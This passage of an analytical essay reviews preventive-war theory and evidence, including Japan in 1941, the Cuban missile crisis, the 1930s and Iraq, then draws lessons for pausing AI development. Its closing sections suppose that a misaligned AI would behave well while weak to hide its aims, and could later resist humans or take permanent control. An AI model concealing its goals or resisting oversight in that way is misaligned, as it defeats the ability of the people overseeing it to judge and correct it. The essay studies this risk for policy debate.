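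Dale Copeland, in an essay published with Levy's and Silverstone's, considers the decision more calculated. Japan's leaders expected economic and military decline as other countries' trade restrictions cut Japan off from essential resources, and they chose what seemed the lesser of two evils. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the preventive argument can apply even to a state that is already weaker, if it fears becoming weaker still. Both accounts explain why Japan might accept poor odds. But a government carefully choosing between evils would have studied those odds, and the Liaison Conferences apparently did not, which supports Levy's explanation or at least suggests haste.

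Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, argues that power shifts and new alliances are common but wars are rare because these changes become dangerous mainly when leaders believe they must act now or never. He thinks this pressure is strong for roughly two to three years and then often fades. Germany's fear of 1917 and Japan's two-year oil supply both fit that range. In 1990 Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for containing Iraq and wearing it down with sanctions. President Bush reportedly answered that there was not enough time politically, because he expected support from allies and voters to weaken.

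The Cuban missile crisis shows how a government can benefit from a little more time to decide. Van Evera recounts that for the first three days most American policymakers found the case for an air attack compelling. If they had been forced to decide in a day, they would probably have bombed Cuba. They worked out the naval quarantine, which Kennedy adopted, only on the fourth day, and on about the twelfth they recognised the value of promising not to invade Cuba, the formula that ended the crisis.

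Declining power may not be the main cause of these wars. *The Past and Future of War* argues that the most aggressive states have been rising powers that want recognition and dominant powers, including imperial Germany, that want still more. Germany in 1914 was gaining on Britain but feared Russia, so its case can support either explanation. Governments can also disagree about whether a power shift reflects a state's decline or its ambition.

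### Whether states use their windows

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage, and he was sceptical that they do. He was writing while Americans debated whether a "window of vulnerability" would tempt the Soviet Union to attack. Germany, for example, did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, even though this was a far better opportunity than Germany had in 1914. Military advantage alone therefore does not explain the timing of wars.

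Lemke's (2003) statistical study, *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that the preventive motive was frequently present when wars began but had no consistent effect on the chance of war. Both can be true because the motive may also be common when peace continues.

Fogg's 2009 MIT thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, used more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. Fogg found that faster shifts in power made war more likely, and that the dissatisfied rising state did not usually provoke the resulting wars. In 2015, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to measure the shifts that states could expect, not just those that occurred, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. Expected shifts fit the theory better because leaders act on forecasts.

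None of these results is conclusive. States often arm because they expect a war, so a fast shift in power may be a result of approaching conflict as well as a cause of it. The measures also miss some of the most important changes. Fogg used a standard index of national power built from figures such as population and industrial output. Levy points out that such measures capture gradual growth but not sudden steps, such as a finished railway, a large arms purchase or a nuclear programme. A weak statistical effect could therefore mean either that the preventive motive matters little or that the index measured the wrong thing.

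### What the record leaves out

People know how these cases ended, which makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. In 1936, Hitler was one of several possible threats to Britain, and many people thought the peace treaty had treated Germany unfairly. Waiting seems foolish now because he later started a world war. If he had died that year and a more cautious government had followed, historians might have praised British patience. Likewise, a defeat does not by itself prove that an attack was unreasonable, though people could have seen at the time that the lack of study in Tokyo and the impatience with inspectors in Washington were mistakes.

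Cases where waiting worked are also easy to overlook. Suppose a hundred declining states each have a window to attack. Ten attack and ninety wait, and nine in each group suffer a disaster. Attacking fails nine times in ten and waiting only one time in ten, but a history of disasters would include nine caused by haste and nine by delay, so a reader might conclude that the two are equally dangerous. Politicians still often cite the 1930s, while few people remember that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites and then did not need to.

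Successful prevention is just as hard to see. If French troops had driven the Germans out of the Rhineland and Hitler had fallen, nobody would have known what the attack had prevented. Many people would have condemned France for attacking a country that was only moving soldiers within its own borders. The argument over Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor is hard to settle for the same reason. These two gaps bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

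### Which lessons carry over to AI

Japan's leaders proved that their country was declining and then treated this as proof that they should attack. Arguments about AI can make the same mistake. Evidence that AI is improving quickly, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, shows that humans may be losing power relative to AI. The claims that a halt would hold, and that humans would do badly without one, need separate evidence.

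The 1930s show the danger of waiting for proof of bad intentions. Britain and France learned what Hitler wanted as they lost the power to stop him easily, and he prolonged their uncertainty by talking about peace. A misaligned AI would have the same reason to behave well while it was weak. Before invading Iraq, American leaders made the opposite mistake and took the absence of proof as a sign of concealment. Governments could have seen beforehand that the cases differed, because in 2003 inspectors were already at work in Iraq and were finding nothing. The ability to inspect AI companies closely would likewise let a government delay a drastic step with less risk, and a company's refusal to allow inspections would be a reason to act sooner.

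Governments can also avoid a deadline like Tokyo's. If officials work out in advance what they would limit, who would enforce the limits and how the limits would end, a few days may be enough for a sound decision. If they begin only after an alarming result, they are likely to choose from the first ideas suggested, as Kennedy's advisers nearly did. A pause in AI development is worth little unless people use it better than Britain and France used the years before 1939. They would need to make more progress on safety during the pause than developers make in improving training methods and accumulating chips.

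Many preventive wars failed, largely because the victims fought back and found allies. A government that halts AI training at home faces no such resistance for now, so those failures are weaker evidence against halting AI than they might seem. The comparison holds fully only if one country attacks another's data centres, or if humans wait until AI systems can resist.

The cases in which waiting succeeded are also hard to apply to AI. The United States relied on deterrence, which might not work against an AI. Britain could yield to the United States because Americans had no wish to conquer it and shared many of its interests. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of an AI more powerful than humans. Britain also had several decades to adjust, whereas humans would have a few years under the shorter AI forecasts.

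The sides that misjudged their windows also survived. France regained its independence within about four years, and Germany and Japan became rich democracies within a generation of their defeats. The historical record cannot include a mistake that left nobody to write about it, so the good results of waiting in the past are weak evidence of how often waiting would lead to humans permanently losing control.
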